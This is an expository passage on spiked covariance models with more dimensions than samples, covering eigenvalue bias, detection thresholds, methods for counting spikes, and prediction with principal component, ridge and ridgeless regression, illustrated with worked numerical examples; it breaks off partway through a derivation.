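# Spiked covariance models with fewer samples than dimensions: estimating the top eigenvalues and predicting with them

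## The model, the data matrix and the prediction problem

A spiked covariance model describes data with many variables in which a few directions have much more variance than all the others. It is used to study principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way of summarising many variables by a few. PCA goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933, and its classical theory assumes few variables and many samples. Much modern data has many variables and few samples. In genomics, for example, a study may have hundreds of patients and millions of genetic variants for each (Johnstone and Paul, 2018, *PCA in High Dimensions*). When samples are this scarce, the largest variances computed from the data are too high, and their directions are partly or wholly wrong. The spiked model is simple enough that mathematicians can calculate the size of these errors and their effect on predictions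 that use those directions.

### Variance along a direction

Suppose two variables each have variance 5 and the covariance between them is 4. On a scatter plot, the samples form an elongated cloud tilted at 45 degrees. The variance is 9 along the cloud's long axis and 1 along its short axis. These two variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvectors point along the two axes.

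A sample x is a vector of p measurements with mean zero. Its covariance matrix Σ is the p by p table of covariances between every pair of variables. The variance along a direction u (a vector of length one) is uᵀΣu. An eigenvector is a direction u that Σ only rescales, so that Σu = ℓu, and the eigenvalue ℓ is the variance along u. The first eigenvector points in the direction of greatest variance, and each later one points in the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

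Nobody observes Σ. An analyst has n samples, stacks them as the rows of an n by p data matrix X, and computes the sample covariance matrix

S = XᵀX/n,

which has its own eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and eigenvectors v₁, v₂, and so on. (In practice one subtracts the sample mean first, which uses up one sample and changes little else.) If p stays fixed while n grows, each λ settles on the matching ℓ and each v on the matching u. If p is of the same order as n, they don't, and the failure is easy to see even in a tiny case. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, drew a 10 by 10 matrix of independent standard normal numbers, for which every population eigenvalue is 1. The sample eigenvalues ran from 3.07 down to 0.003, a ratio of about a thousand, although no direction in the population had more variance than any other.

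### A few spikes and a tail

The spiked model comes from the same paper. One of Johnstone's data sets held 162 recordings of a single speech sound by about 50 men, with 256 numbers for each recording, so p was already larger than n. Three sample eigenvalues stood clear of the rest. Johnstone asked whether a few large population eigenvalues would pull up the other sample eigenvalues too, and to study this proposed a population with a fixed number of eigenvalues above 1 and all the remaining ones equal to 1. With a general level τ in place of 1, and a single large eigenvalue ℓ, the covariance matrix is

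Σ = τI + (ℓ − τ)uuᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. The variance is ℓ along u and τ along each of the p − 1 directions at right angles to it. The large eigenvalue is the spike, and the small ones make up the tail. More spikes mean more terms of the same kind, but their number stays small however large p becomes. Some authors attach the word "spike" to the excess ℓ − τ instead, so it pays to check before borrowing a formula; ℓ is the whole eigenvalue.

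The model has a second form, which is often the easier one to believe. Each sample is a hidden cause plus noise:

x = √(ℓ − τ) · f · u + √τ · z.

Here f is a random number with variance 1, drawn afresh for each sample, and z is a vector of p independent noise terms, each with variance 1. The variance along u is ℓ, of which the hidden cause contributes ℓ − τ and the noise contributes τ. Statisticians call this a factor model. In Johnstone and Paul's electrocardiogram example, each heartbeat is the sum of an average beat, a few modes of variation with random strengths, and measurement noise. In finance, x is a list of asset returns and the hidden causes are factors that move many assets together.

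The factor form also explains where very large spikes come from. Fan and Wang (2015), in *Asymptotics of Empirical Eigen-structure for Ultra-high Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, consider causes that affect variables throughout the data set. If such a cause's typical effect on each variable stays the same as more variables are added, the squared effects add up and the spike grows in proportion to p. For example, if the cause contributes 0.1 to the variance of a typical variable and the noise contributes 1, the spike is 11 with 100 variables and 10,001 with 100,000. A cause that affects only a fixed set of variables produces a spike that stays the same size as p grows.

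Setting every small eigenvalue equal to τ gives the simplest formulas. Seo (2026), in *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix*, considers this flat tail too restrictive for much real data and lets the tail eigenvalues differ, provided they all stay between two fixed positive bounds.

### More dimensions than samples

When p exceeds n, S cannot have full rank because it is a sum of n rank-one terms xᵢxᵢᵀ/n. So at most n of the p sample eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvectors for the other p − n are orthogonal to every sample, so the sample variance along them is zero even though the population variance along them is at least τ.

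Nothing is lost by moving to a smaller matrix. The Gram matrix

K = XXᵀ/n

is n by n, and its entry in row i and column j is the inner product of samples i and j, divided by n. Suppose w is an eigenvector of K, so that Kw = λw. Multiply both sides by Xᵀ and the equation becomes S(Xᵀw) = λ(Xᵀw). Every nonzero eigenvalue of K is therefore an eigenvalue of S, and the same argument works in reverse. The eigenvectors convert just as easily: Fan and Wang use the formula v = Xᵀw/√(nλ), where the square root brings v back to length one. With 100 samples of 100,000 variables, this replaces a matrix of ten billion entries by one of ten thousand.

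The Gram matrix is a theoretical tool as well as a saving. In coordinates along the population eigenvectors it becomes a sum over dimensions,

K = (ℓ₁z₁z₁ᵀ + ℓ₂z₂z₂ᵀ + … + ℓₚzₚzₚᵀ)/n,

where zⱼ lists the n standardised values of the j-th coordinate. One can now treat the p coordinates as if they were samples and n as if it were the dimension. A problem with far too few samples turns into one with plenty, and Fan and Wang build their proofs on this exchange.

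### Predicting an outcome

In the prediction problem each sample also has an outcome y, and the linear model states that

y = xᵀβ + ε,

where β is an unknown vector of p coefficients and ε is noise with variance σ². From the n training pairs an analyst computes an estimate β̂, and then predicts x₀ᵀβ̂ for a new sample x₀. The expected squared error of that prediction is σ², which no method can remove, plus the prediction risk

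R(β̂) = (β̂ − β)ᵀΣ(β̂ − β).

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) defines the risk this way. If dⱼ is the error of β̂ along the population eigenvector uⱼ, the risk is ℓ₁d₁² + ℓ₂d₂² + … + ℓₚdₚ². With a spike eigenvalue of 9 and tail eigenvalues of 1, an error along the spike adds nine times as much to the risk as the same error along a tail direction.

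Ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training data, has no unique answer when p > n. If the n samples are linearly independent, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the training outcomes exactly, including their noise. The analyst needs a further rule for choosing the coefficients, and three are common.

Principal component regression (PCR) keeps only the k leading sample eigenvectors. As Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, describe it, the analyst projects the data onto those k directions and then runs least squares on the k new variables. Zhao (2026), in *De-floored Principal Component Regression*, writes the result as a sum. With cᵢ = vᵢᵀXᵀy/n, where y now stands for the vector of all n outcomes, it is

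β̂ = (c₁/λ₁)v₁ + … + (cₖ/λₖ)vₖ.

The number cᵢ is the sample covariance between the outcome and the data's coordinate along vᵢ, and λᵢ is the sample variance of that coordinate. The ratio cᵢ/λᵢ is therefore the slope from regressing the outcome on that coordinate alone.

Ridge regression keeps every direction and penalises long coefficient vectors. It minimises the average squared training error plus α times the squared length of the coefficients, for some α > 0, and the solution is

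β̂ = (XᵀX + nαI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The minimum-norm interpolator is what remains of ridge regression as α shrinks to zero, hence its other name, ridgeless regression. Of all the coefficient vectors that fit the training data exactly it is the shortest, and when X has rank n its formula is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Hastie and colleagues recall that gradient descent on the squared training error also converges to this vector, without anyone explicitly choosing it, if the coefficients start at zero and the step is small enough.

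The three methods look less alike than they are. Each is a weighted sum of the terms cᵢvᵢ over the nonzero sample eigenvalues, and only the weights differ:

| Method | Weight on cᵢvᵢ |
|---|---|
| PCR with k components | 1/λᵢ for i ≤ k, then 0 |
| Ridge regression | 1/(λᵢ + α) |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 1/λᵢ for every nonzero λᵢ |

PCR with all n components is thus the minimum-norm interpolator. If a sample eigenvalue is too large, its weight is too small in all three methods.

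How much this matters depends on alignment, the degree to which β lies along the spike directions. Green and Romanov measure alignment by the share of β's squared length on each population eigenvector. Zhao also weights each direction by its variance, which gives its share of the predictable variation in y. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, with 100,000 dimensions, one spike eigenvalue of 10,000, all other eigenvalues equal to 1, and a β with equal components along every eigenvector, the spike direction holds a hundred-thousandth of β's squared length but accounts for about 9% of the predictable variation.

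### Where the noise eigenvalues fall

Since the weights depend on the λᵢ, it helps to know what values these take when the population has no spike at all. Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur answered this in 1967. Let n and p grow together with p/n approaching γ, and let every population eigenvalue equal τ. The nonzero sample eigenvalues then fill a band, the bulk, whose edges are

b₋ = τ(1 − √γ)² and b₊ = τ(1 + √γ)².

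Inside the band the proportion of sample eigenvalues near a value x follows the density

√((b₊ − x)(x − b₋)) / (2πγτx).

For γ above 1, this density accounts for only a fraction 1/γ of the eigenvalues. The other p − n eigenvalues, a fraction 1 − 1/γ, are exactly zero because S has rank at most n.

Exchanging samples and dimensions shows why the formula for the edges still holds when p exceeds n. If τ = 1 and we treat the columns of X as p samples in n dimensions, their covariance matrix is XXᵀ/p, with ratio n/p = 1/γ, and its eigenvalues lie between (1 − 1/√γ)² and (1 + 1/√γ)². The Gram matrix is γ times this matrix, so its edges are (√γ − 1)² and (√γ + 1)².

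The bulk is centred near γτ because the total sample variance, which is about the same as the population total pτ, is spread over only n nonzero eigenvalues. When p is far above n, nearly the whole bulk clusters around γτ. This value is the tail floor, the amount that the tail adds, roughly, to every nonzero sample eigenvalue.

*Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (Baik and Silverstein, 2004) sets out two more facts that make the bulk a useful baseline. When the data are pure noise, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to the upper edge of the bulk and the smallest nonzero one to the lower edge. Adding a fixed number of spikes does not change the bulk's limiting shape, because the spikes are a vanishing fraction of the eigenvalues. These results require a finite fourth moment but not Gaussian data, and they hold for γ below, at and above 1. Some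 of the best-known work on the model does not cover γ > 1. For example, *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) assumes γ ≤ 1 throughout.

### Two limits and two examples

The Marchenko–Pastur law is a statement about a limit, and so are most of the exact formulas for spiked models. Authors take the limit in two ways. In the first, p/n stays at a fixed γ while both numbers grow; Green and Romanov and Johnstone and Paul work this way. In the second, p/n itself grows without bound. Seo, for example, lets p grow like a power of n greater than one. (There is also a more extreme version with n fixed and only p growing, which *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012) calls the high dimension, low sample size domain.)

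In the second limit, the centre of the bulk, γτ, tends to infinity, and *On spiked eigenvalues of a renormalized sample covariance matrix from multi-population* (2024) notes that every nonzero sample eigenvalue does too. Seo handles this by rescaling the data so that, for τ = 1, the bulk edges are √γ + 1/√γ ± 2. Multiplying these by √γ recovers the edges above. Fan and Wang keep the usual units and let the spikes grow as well, fast enough that p/(nℓ) stays bounded.

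A real data set has one n and one p, which don't determine which limit applies. El Karoui (2008) made this point in *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* and partly resolved the difficulty by proving that the formula for the largest noise eigenvalue is the same in both limits. In a simulation of 10,000 noise matrices of size 50 by 50,000, the theoretical 95th percentile fell at about the 96th percentile of the simulated values. The upper edge can therefore be trusted even at p/n = 1,000 with only 50 samples.

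Two numerical examples, one for each kind of data, make the formulas concrete.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples n | 100 | 100 |
| Dimensions p | 400 | 100,000 |
| Ratio γ | 4 | 1,000 |
| Tail τ | 1 | 1 |
| Spike ℓ | 9 | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 |
| Zero sample eigenvalues | 300 | 99,900 |
| Bulk edges | 1 and 9 | about 938 and 1,064 |

In Example A, directions that all have variance 1 in the population produce a bulk of sample eigenvalues ranging from 1 to 9. The true spike also happens to be 9, so noise alone can produce a sample eigenvalue close to the true spike.

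In Example B, the bulk is narrow and far from the true values. Both features follow from the Gram matrix. With noise alone, each diagonal entry is the squared length of a sample divided by n, which is about 100,000/100 = 1,000. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two unrelated samples divided by n, with a random sign and a typical size of about √100,000/100 ≈ 3.16. A symmetric 100 by 100 matrix of such random entries has eigenvalues between roughly −63 and 63, since 2 × 3.16 × √100 ≈ 63. Adding the 1,000 from the diagonal gives a band from about 937 to 1,063, which matches the Marchenko–Pastur result up to rounding and a small correction. The eigenvalues in this band nearly follow a semicircle, the limiting shape that *Liberating dimension and spectral norm* (2024) credits to Bai and Yin for the case where p/n grows without bound.

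The three spikes in Example B represent hidden causes that contribute about 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 to the variance of a typical variable, compared with a noise variance of 1. Even the smallest spike has a hundred times the variance of any tail direction. Spikes appear in a sample only in combination with the noise, so whether 100 samples can reveal a spike depends on the detection threshold, the spike size above which a sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk. Comparing the spikes directly with the sample eigenvalues that noise alone produces is not a reliable test. The smallest spike is only about a tenth of the size of those eigenvalues, the middle one falls within their range, and only the largest is plainly bigger, which would suggest that only the spike of 10,000 can be detected.

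## Deciding which sample eigenvalues are real

In fact, 100 samples are enough to detect all three spikes in Example B, including the spike of 100, because the noise lifts a spike's sample eigenvalue along with those of the tail. For a flat tail, a spike's sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk when

ℓ > τ(1 + √γ).

This detection threshold is about 33 in Example B and exactly 3 in Example A.

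### When a spike leaves the bulk

Nadler's *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2008) derives the threshold with ordinary matrix algebra. Nadler chooses coordinates so that the first axis points along the spike. The sample covariance matrix then consists of the sample variance s along the spike, the sample covariances between the spike coordinate and each of the other p − 1 coordinates, and the sample covariance matrix C of those other coordinates. C contains only noise, so its nonzero eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ fill the Marchenko–Pastur bulk.

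Now rotate the tail axes to line up with the eigenvectors of C. The new matrix has s and the μⱼ on its diagonal, and zeros everywhere else except in the first row and column. Those hold the covariances bⱼ between the spike coordinate and the rotated tail coordinates. The eigenvalues λ of such a matrix solve

λ − s = b₁²/(λ − μ₁) + … + bₙ²/(λ − μₙ).

In the population, the spike coordinate is uncorrelated with every tail coordinate. In a sample the covariances are not exactly zero, and bⱼ² averages ℓμⱼ/n. Each of these accidental covariances pushes the top eigenvalue up a little, and there are n of them. When n and p are large the randomness averages out, s settles on ℓ, and the equation becomes

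λ = ℓ + (ℓ/n)[μ₁/(λ − μ₁) + … + μₙ/(λ − μₙ)].

Dividing both sides by ℓλ and simplifying gives

1/ℓ = the average of 1/(λ − μⱼ) over the n noise eigenvalues.

The spike equals the harmonic mean of the distances from its sample eigenvalue to the noise eigenvalues. In Example A the noise eigenvalues average 4, so a spike of 9 should produce a sample eigenvalue near 4 + 9 = 13.

For a flat tail the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the exact answer. If A is the average on the right-hand side, the law implies that λ = 1/A + γτ/(1 − τA). Setting A = 1/ℓ gives the limiting position of the sample eigenvalue:

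ρ = ℓ(1 + γτ/(ℓ − τ)).

The spike must exceed a threshold for λ to lie above the bulk. As λ moves down towards the bulk, the distances shrink, but their harmonic mean falls only to τ(1 + √γ), which it reaches when λ is at the upper edge. If the spike is smaller than this, the equation has no solution above the bulk, and the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the edge, as it would with pure noise.

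The same matrix gives the overlap χ, the squared cosine of the angle between the population and sample eigenvectors. Before rescaling, the sample eigenvector has 1 as its first entry and bⱼ/(λ − μⱼ) as the others, so

χ = 1/(1 + b₁²/(λ − μ₁)² + … + bₙ²/(λ − μₙ)²).

The sum in the denominator also appears when one differentiates the equation for λ with respect to ℓ. Substituting one into the other gives χ = (ℓ/ρ)(dρ/dℓ), which for a flat tail is

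χ = (1 − γτ²/(ℓ − τ)²)/(1 + γτ/(ℓ − τ)).

The overlap is therefore the percentage by which the sample eigenvalue rises when the spike rises by one per cent. It falls to zero at the threshold and stays zero below it.

In Example A, a spike of 9 appears at 9 × (1 + 4/8) = 13.5, which is 50% above its true value. Its overlap is 0.9375/1.5 = 0.625, an angle of about 38 degrees. A spike of 4 is above the threshold, but it appears at 9.33, only just outside the bulk, with an overlap of 0.24. A spike of 2 is below the threshold, so the largest sample eigenvalue is near 9 and its eigenvector is unrelated to the spike.

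In Example B the upper edge is 1,064, and the three spikes appear at about 1,110, 2,001 and 11,000. Detecting a spike is much easier than finding its direction. For example, the spike of 100 is three times the threshold, but its overlap is only 0.08.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found the threshold, now often called the BBP threshold after their initials. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they conjectured that real data have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein proved the formula for ρ at every fixed γ, for both real and complex data, Gaussian or not. Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model*, showed that the eigenvectors go through the same transition for real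 Gaussian data with γ below 1. Nadler's formula for the overlap also holds for γ above 1.

Baik and Silverstein also found that a population eigenvalue far enough *below* the tail produces an isolated small sample eigenvalue when γ is below 1, but not when γ is above 1.

They checked the formula by simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 samples. For these sizes the threshold is 2.41 and the upper edge is 5.83, and spikes of 3 and 4 should appear at 6 and 6.67. They appeared at 5.85 and 6.40 in one Gaussian data set, and at 6.01 and 6.73 in one of random ±1 values. A weak spike can be hard to recognise even with 1,000 samples, because the 5.85 in the Gaussian data is almost exactly the largest eigenvalue expected from noise alone.

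### How much the top eigenvalue varies

A sample eigenvalue counts as a spike if it is far enough from the edge. How far depends on the eigenvalue's random variation, which differs in kind above and below the threshold.

Above the threshold, most of the variation comes from s, the sample variance along the spike. This is an average over n samples, so its error is approximately Gaussian and shrinks like n^(−1/2). For Gaussian data, the variance of the sample eigenvalue is approximately

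(2ℓ²/n)(1 − γτ²/(ℓ − τ)²).

The first factor is the variance of s. *Edgeworth corrections for spiked eigenvalues of non-Gaussian sample covariance matrices with applications* (Wei, Hu and Bai, 2026) gives this formula for τ = 1 and any fixed γ. For non-Gaussian data, the paper adds a term that matters only if a few variables dominate the spike's eigenvector. In Example A the standard deviation is 1.23, so a spike of 9 usually produces a sample eigenvalue between about 11 and 16.

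Below the threshold, the top eigenvalue is just the outermost of many noise eigenvalues. Neighbouring eigenvalues of a random matrix repel one another, which holds the outermost one close to its expected place. Its variation shrinks faster, like n^(−2/3), and follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, a lopsided bell curve that Craig Tracy and Harold Widom discovered in the 1990s. For noise of variance τ, one unit of this distribution corresponds to

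τ(√n + √p)(1/√n + 1/√p)^(1/3)/n.

In Example A, the Tracy–Widom scale is 0.16, so the largest noise eigenvalue averages about 8.8 and exceeds 9.16 in 5% of data sets. With eight times as many samples and the same γ, the Gaussian variation would shrink by a factor of 2.8 and the Tracy–Widom variation by a factor of 4.

The threshold for detecting a spike is sharp only in the limit as the sample size and dimension grow together. With 100 samples, a spike of 9 produces a sample eigenvalue several standard deviations above the cutoff of 9.16. The sample eigenvalue for a spike of 4 has a limiting value of 9.33 and a standard deviation of about 0.4, so it often falls below the cutoff.

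Nadler shows the finite-size behavior in a simulation with 50 samples and 200 dimensions (γ = 4, as in Example A). As the noise level rises, the overlap falls smoothly until the two largest sample eigenvalues cross, at a noise standard deviation of about 1.85. The first eigenvector then comes from noise, and the overlap drops abruptly. In the limiting formula, the transition is at about 1.98.

In a second simulation, with 600 dimensions, Nadler adds samples one by one. The overlap climbs, drops sharply at 77 samples and then recovers to about 0.5. The limiting formula gives a minimum of 38 samples here, so a noise eigenvalue can briefly exceed a spike even with twice that many. Nadler warns that if the spike is weak and the data are resampled to measure an eigenvector's uncertainty, the leading eigenvector of some resamples will be pure noise.

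### Spikes below the threshold

The whole spectrum might contain more information about a weak spike than the largest eigenvalue alone. In *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013) studied how well any test could distinguish pure noise from noise with one spike in an unknown direction. Below the threshold the two cases are contiguous, meaning that any event whose probability tends to zero in one case also has probability tending to zero in the other. So no test based on the sample eigenvalues can drive both of its error rates to zero, however large n and p become.

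The sample eigenvalues can still give weak evidence of a spike below the threshold. A 5% test on the largest eigenvalue detects such a spike only 5% of the time, which is also its false alarm rate. The likelihood-ratio test, which uses all the sample eigenvalues, does better, and Onatski and colleagues found that its power is close to the highest possible. A positive result would suggest that a spike exists, but the leading sample eigenvector would still give no information about the spike's direction.

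All of this assumes that the spike could point in any direction. The detection limit changes if the spike's eigenvector is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. Suppose the undetectable spike of 2 in Example A involves only 20 of the 400 variables, and an analyst knows which 20. Dropping the others reduces γ from 4 to 0.2 and the threshold from 3 to 1.45. The spike's sample eigenvalue is then 2.4, outside a bulk that ends at 2.09, and its overlap is 0.67.

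Normally the analyst has to find those variables first, which can be very hard. If the spike is spread evenly over the 20, each has a variance of 1.05, compared with 1 for the others, but with 100 samples the standard error of a sample variance is about 0.14. Sparse PCA methods search for directions of high variance with few nonzero entries.

*Consistency of Sparse PCA in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Contexts* (2011) works out when such a search can succeed as p outgrows n. Suppose the spike grows like p^a and the number of nonzero entries in its eigenvector grows like p^b. Ordinary PCA finds the eigenvector's direction only if a exceeds 1. Sparse PCA also finds it when a is at most 1, provided that b is smaller than a. If b is larger than a, even an oracle method given the positions of the nonzero entries ends up with a direction at right angles to the true one. With 100,000 variables,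 a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 correspond to a spike of about 316 on 18 variables, which sparse PCA can find but ordinary PCA can't.

This advantage has two limits. A hidden cause that affects most variables does not produce a sparse eigenvector. And even when the eigenvector is sparse and the data contain enough information to estimate it, known fast algorithms may not be able to do so. *No Statistical-Computational Gap in Spiked Matrix Models with Generative Network Priors* treats sparse PCA as a leading example of this gap between what the data determine and what such algorithms can recover.

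### Counting spikes when the tail is flat

If the tail is flat, the Tracy–Widom distribution gives a cutoff for the largest noise eigenvalue. Kritchman and Nadler used this cutoff in 2008 to count spikes. Starting from the largest sample eigenvalue, the analyst estimates the noise variance τ from the eigenvalues not yet accepted as spikes, calculates the cutoff for that variance, and accepts the eigenvalue as a spike if it exceeds the cutoff. The count stops at the first eigenvalue that doesn't. At a 5% level, the rule has about a 5% chance of counting one spike too many. It also assumes that the largest noise eigenvalues behave as they would under Gaussian noise.

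For each sample eigenvalue above the bulk edge, the rule of Wei and colleagues estimates the spike that would have produced it, then calculates how low the sample eigenvalue of a spike that size could plausibly fall. The observed eigenvalue counts as a spike if it lies above that limit. Earlier versions of the rule calculated the limit from the Gaussian distribution. Wei and colleagues use an Edgeworth expansion, which corrects for the skewness that remains when n is finite. They assume that all the tail eigenvalues equal 1.

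They tested the rule on strongly skewed data with spikes of 5, 4.5 and 4. The entries are the percentage of 1,000 data sets in which each rule gave a wrong count:

| Rule | p = 15, n = 50 | p = 120, n = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth limit | 24.4 | 2.5 |
| Gaussian limit | 29.5 | 29.7 |
| Kritchman and Nadler's test | 24.0 | 14.2 |
| Fixed margin above the edge | 23.8 | 5.6 |

The last rule counts the sample eigenvalues above (1 + √γ)² + n^(−1/3)√γ, which is 9.43 in Example A. It does nearly as well as the Edgeworth correction and takes far less work. For Gaussian and uniform data, Wei and colleagues report no particular advantage for their method. These simulations all have p ≤ 0.3n, so they offer little guidance for p > n, where the bulk is wider and a spike must be larger to separate from it.

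Even a correct count may not be the right number of components to use. Donoho and Ghorbani (2018), in *Optimal covariance estimation for condition number loss in the spiked model*, look for the best estimate of the whole covariance matrix when the error that matters is the uneven distortion of variances in different directions. They consider estimators that keep the sample eigenvectors and change only the eigenvalues. With γ = 50 and τ = 1, spikes above 8.1 are detectable and the bulk ends at 65. Yet the best estimator treats every sample eigenvalue up to 104 as part of the tail, which means ignoring all spikes below 53. By the formula for χ, a spike of 53 has an overlap of one half. Below that, the sample eigenvector contains more noise than signal, however certain it is that a spike exists. (Choosing the number of components for prediction is a separate problem again.)

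### How an uneven tail produces false spikes

Real tails are rarely flat, and an error in the assumed shape of the tail can do more damage than any of the differences between tests in the table. The harmonic-mean equation holds for any tail, because its derivation never used the tail's shape. Nadler uses this to show that a large enough spike appears at

ρ(ℓ) = ℓ + γℓ × (the average of t/(ℓ − t) over the tail eigenvalues t).

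As ℓ decreases from large values, ρ(ℓ) falls to a minimum and then rises. The minimum is the upper edge of the bulk, and the ℓ where it occurs is the detection threshold. When every t equals τ, these results reduce to the formulas for a flat tail.

Suppose Example A has no spike and its tail variances still average 1, but a fifth of the directions have variance 3 and the rest have variance 0.5. The upper edge of the sample eigenvalues rises from 9 to 12.5, and the threshold for detecting a spike rises from 3 to 5.7. About seven of the 100 nonzero sample eigenvalues now lie above 9.16, the cutoff for a flat tail with the same average, so an analyst who uses that cutoff will report about seven spikes where there are none. This uneven tail would also hide a true spike of 5, which would be detectable against a flat tail.

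A higher γ makes the bulk relatively narrow, which might seem to help, but the Tracy–Widom variation is narrower still. For γ far above 1, Nadler approximates the upper edge by

γm + 2√γ · √(m² + v),

where m and v are the mean and variance of the tail eigenvalues. If the tail in Example B has the same two levels, the edge rises from 1,064 to about 1,092. That is less than 3%, but the largest noise eigenvalue has a standard deviation of only about 2, and roughly nine noise eigenvalues lie above the flat-tail cutoff.

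Cai, Han and Pan (2017), in *Limiting laws for divergent spiked eigenvalues and largest non-spiked eigenvalue*, found the same weakness in the high-dimensional versions of AIC and BIC, two popular criteria that choose the number of components by weighing fit against complexity. Both depend heavily on a flat tail and may fail without one. Cai and colleagues also proved that the largest eigenvalue that does not come from a spike still follows the Tracy–Widom distribution when the tail is uneven and the spikes are far larger than p/n. An edge test therefore remains possible in principle, but its centre and scale now depend on the whole unknown tail. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, similarly found that for a broad class of noise matrices the threshold depends on the entire limiting distribution of the noise singular values.

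### Counting spikes when the tail is uneven

Parallel analysis, a method from psychology, estimates the edge by shuffling the values of each variable independently across the samples. This removes all correlation between variables but keeps each variable's variance. The largest eigenvalue of the shuffled data shows how large an eigenvalue can become without correlation, and the analyst keeps the components of the real data whose eigenvalues exceed their shuffled counterparts. Dobriban and Owen (2019) replaced the shuffling with a direct calculation of the edge.

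The method allows variables to have different variances, but it assumes that the noise in different variables is uncorrelated. In the two-level version of Example A, it works if the directions of variance 3 are 80 noisier variables. If those directions are mixtures of many variables, every variable has a variance of about 1, so the shuffled data have an edge near 9 and the seven false spikes return.

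A very large spike can also hide a smaller one, because shuffling leaves the large spike's variance in the data. Suppose the spikes of 10,000 and 100 in Example B occur together, each spread evenly over the variables. The average variance of a variable is then 1.1, so the shuffled data have an edge near 1,170. The spike of 100 produces a sample eigenvalue near 1,110, which is below that edge, so it goes undetected. To avoid this, Dobriban and Owen remove each large component before testing the next.

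Adjusted eigenvalue thresholding (Fan, Guo and Zheng, 2022) first rescales every variable to variance 1. It then removes the upward bias from each large sample eigenvalue, using its distances to the smaller sample eigenvalues as in the harmonic-mean equation, and counts the corrected values above 1 + √γ. Rescaling handles variables with different units or noise levels, but not correlated noise. In the mixed version of Example A, the noise eigenvalues near 12.5 would have corrected values near 5.7, well above the threshold of 3.

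Bulk matching (Ke, Ma and Lin, 2023) estimates the shape of the tail from the sample eigenvalues in the middle of the bulk, where a few spikes have almost no influence. It assumes that the tail eigenvalues follow a gamma distribution, a flexible two-parameter family, and finds the parameters that best reproduce the middle of the observed spectrum. The fitted model then predicts where the largest noise eigenvalue should fall. Correlated noise is not a problem in itself, because the method uses only eigenvalues, but a tail that doesn't resemble any gamma distribution could be one.

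Ding, Hu and Xie (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Multiplier Bootstrap Inference for Spectral Edges of Large Covariance Matrices*, avoid choosing a shape. They multiply each sample's contribution to the covariance matrix by a random weight with mean 1, recompute the eigenvalues, and repeat this 2,000 times. The analyst picks a number r₀ larger than the plausible number of spikes and records the r₀-th largest eigenvalue each time. The weights vary enough to make this eigenvalue's distribution approximately Gaussian, so its standard deviation gives a confidence interval for the edge without Tracy–Widom constants. The weights also shift the edge, which the method corrects by comparing the average reweighted eigenvalue with the original one. Sample eigenvalues above the top of the interval count as spikes.

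The theory allows any reasonably regular tail, provided that p/n and the tail eigenvalues stay bounded. This generality makes detection somewhat less sensitive. A spike must exceed the threshold by more than about n^(−1/6) to be detected, whereas the best possible margin is about n^(−1/3).

In simulations with 750 dimensions, 500 samples, three tail shapes and up to two spikes, Ding and colleagues' nominal 95% intervals contained the true edge 93.8% to 95.3% of the time. For these tests they set r₀ to one more than the true number of spikes, which an analyst would not know. In practice they suggest r₀ ≈ 3 log n, which looks risky for small samples. In Example A it selects the 13th eigenvalue, which for pure noise lies near 6.7, far below the edge at 9. A cutoff there would count several noise eigenvalues as spikes.

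Ding and colleagues also compared methods on two genetic data sets, each with 400 people from five populations. Differences between the averages of five groups span at most four directions, so they took four as the correct number of spikes.

| Method | Gene expression, p = 200 | Genotypes, p = 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap edge | 4 | 4 |
| Parallel analysis | 4 | 3 |
| Adjusted eigenvalue thresholding | 4 | 3 |
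| Bulk matching | 4 | 3 |
| Bai and Ng's information criterion | 3 | 0 |
| Empirical Kaiser criterion | 31 | 288 |

The last two rows show how badly a method can do outside its intended setting. Bai and Ng designed their criterion for economic factors that affect nearly every variable, with spikes that grow in proportion to p. The Kaiser criterion is based on an old rule that keeps every eigenvalue above 1. In Example A, that rule would keep all 100 nonzero eigenvalues of pure noise.

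The difference between three and four is harder to interpret. Two of the five European populations in the genotype data are British people and Utah residents of northern and western European ancestry, who are genetically very similar. The direction that separates them may well be below the detection threshold. In that case, three would be the better answer, or the fourth spike may reflect something other than the population labels. The agreement of three methods with different assumptions is good evidence for at least three spikes, but the fourth is uncertain.

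## Judging the accuracy of a top eigenvalue and its direction

The spike of 100 in Example B shows that a sample eigenvalue can be clear evidence of a spike and still be a very poor estimate of its size. Detection depends on how far the sample eigenvalue is from the edge of the bulk, whereas accuracy depends on the size of the spike relative to the tail floor. With several spikes, the accuracy of each direction also depends on the distances between adjacent spikes.

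### The tail floor

When p is far above n, a short calculation with the Gram matrix gives the size of both errors. Split the matrix into the spike's part and the tail's part:

K = ℓzzᵀ/n + T.

Here z lists the samples' standardised coordinates along the spike, and T is the Gram matrix of the tail alone. As in the pure-noise calculation for Example B, the diagonal entries of T stay close to their mean, the tail floor:

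a = (sum of the tail eigenvalues)/n.

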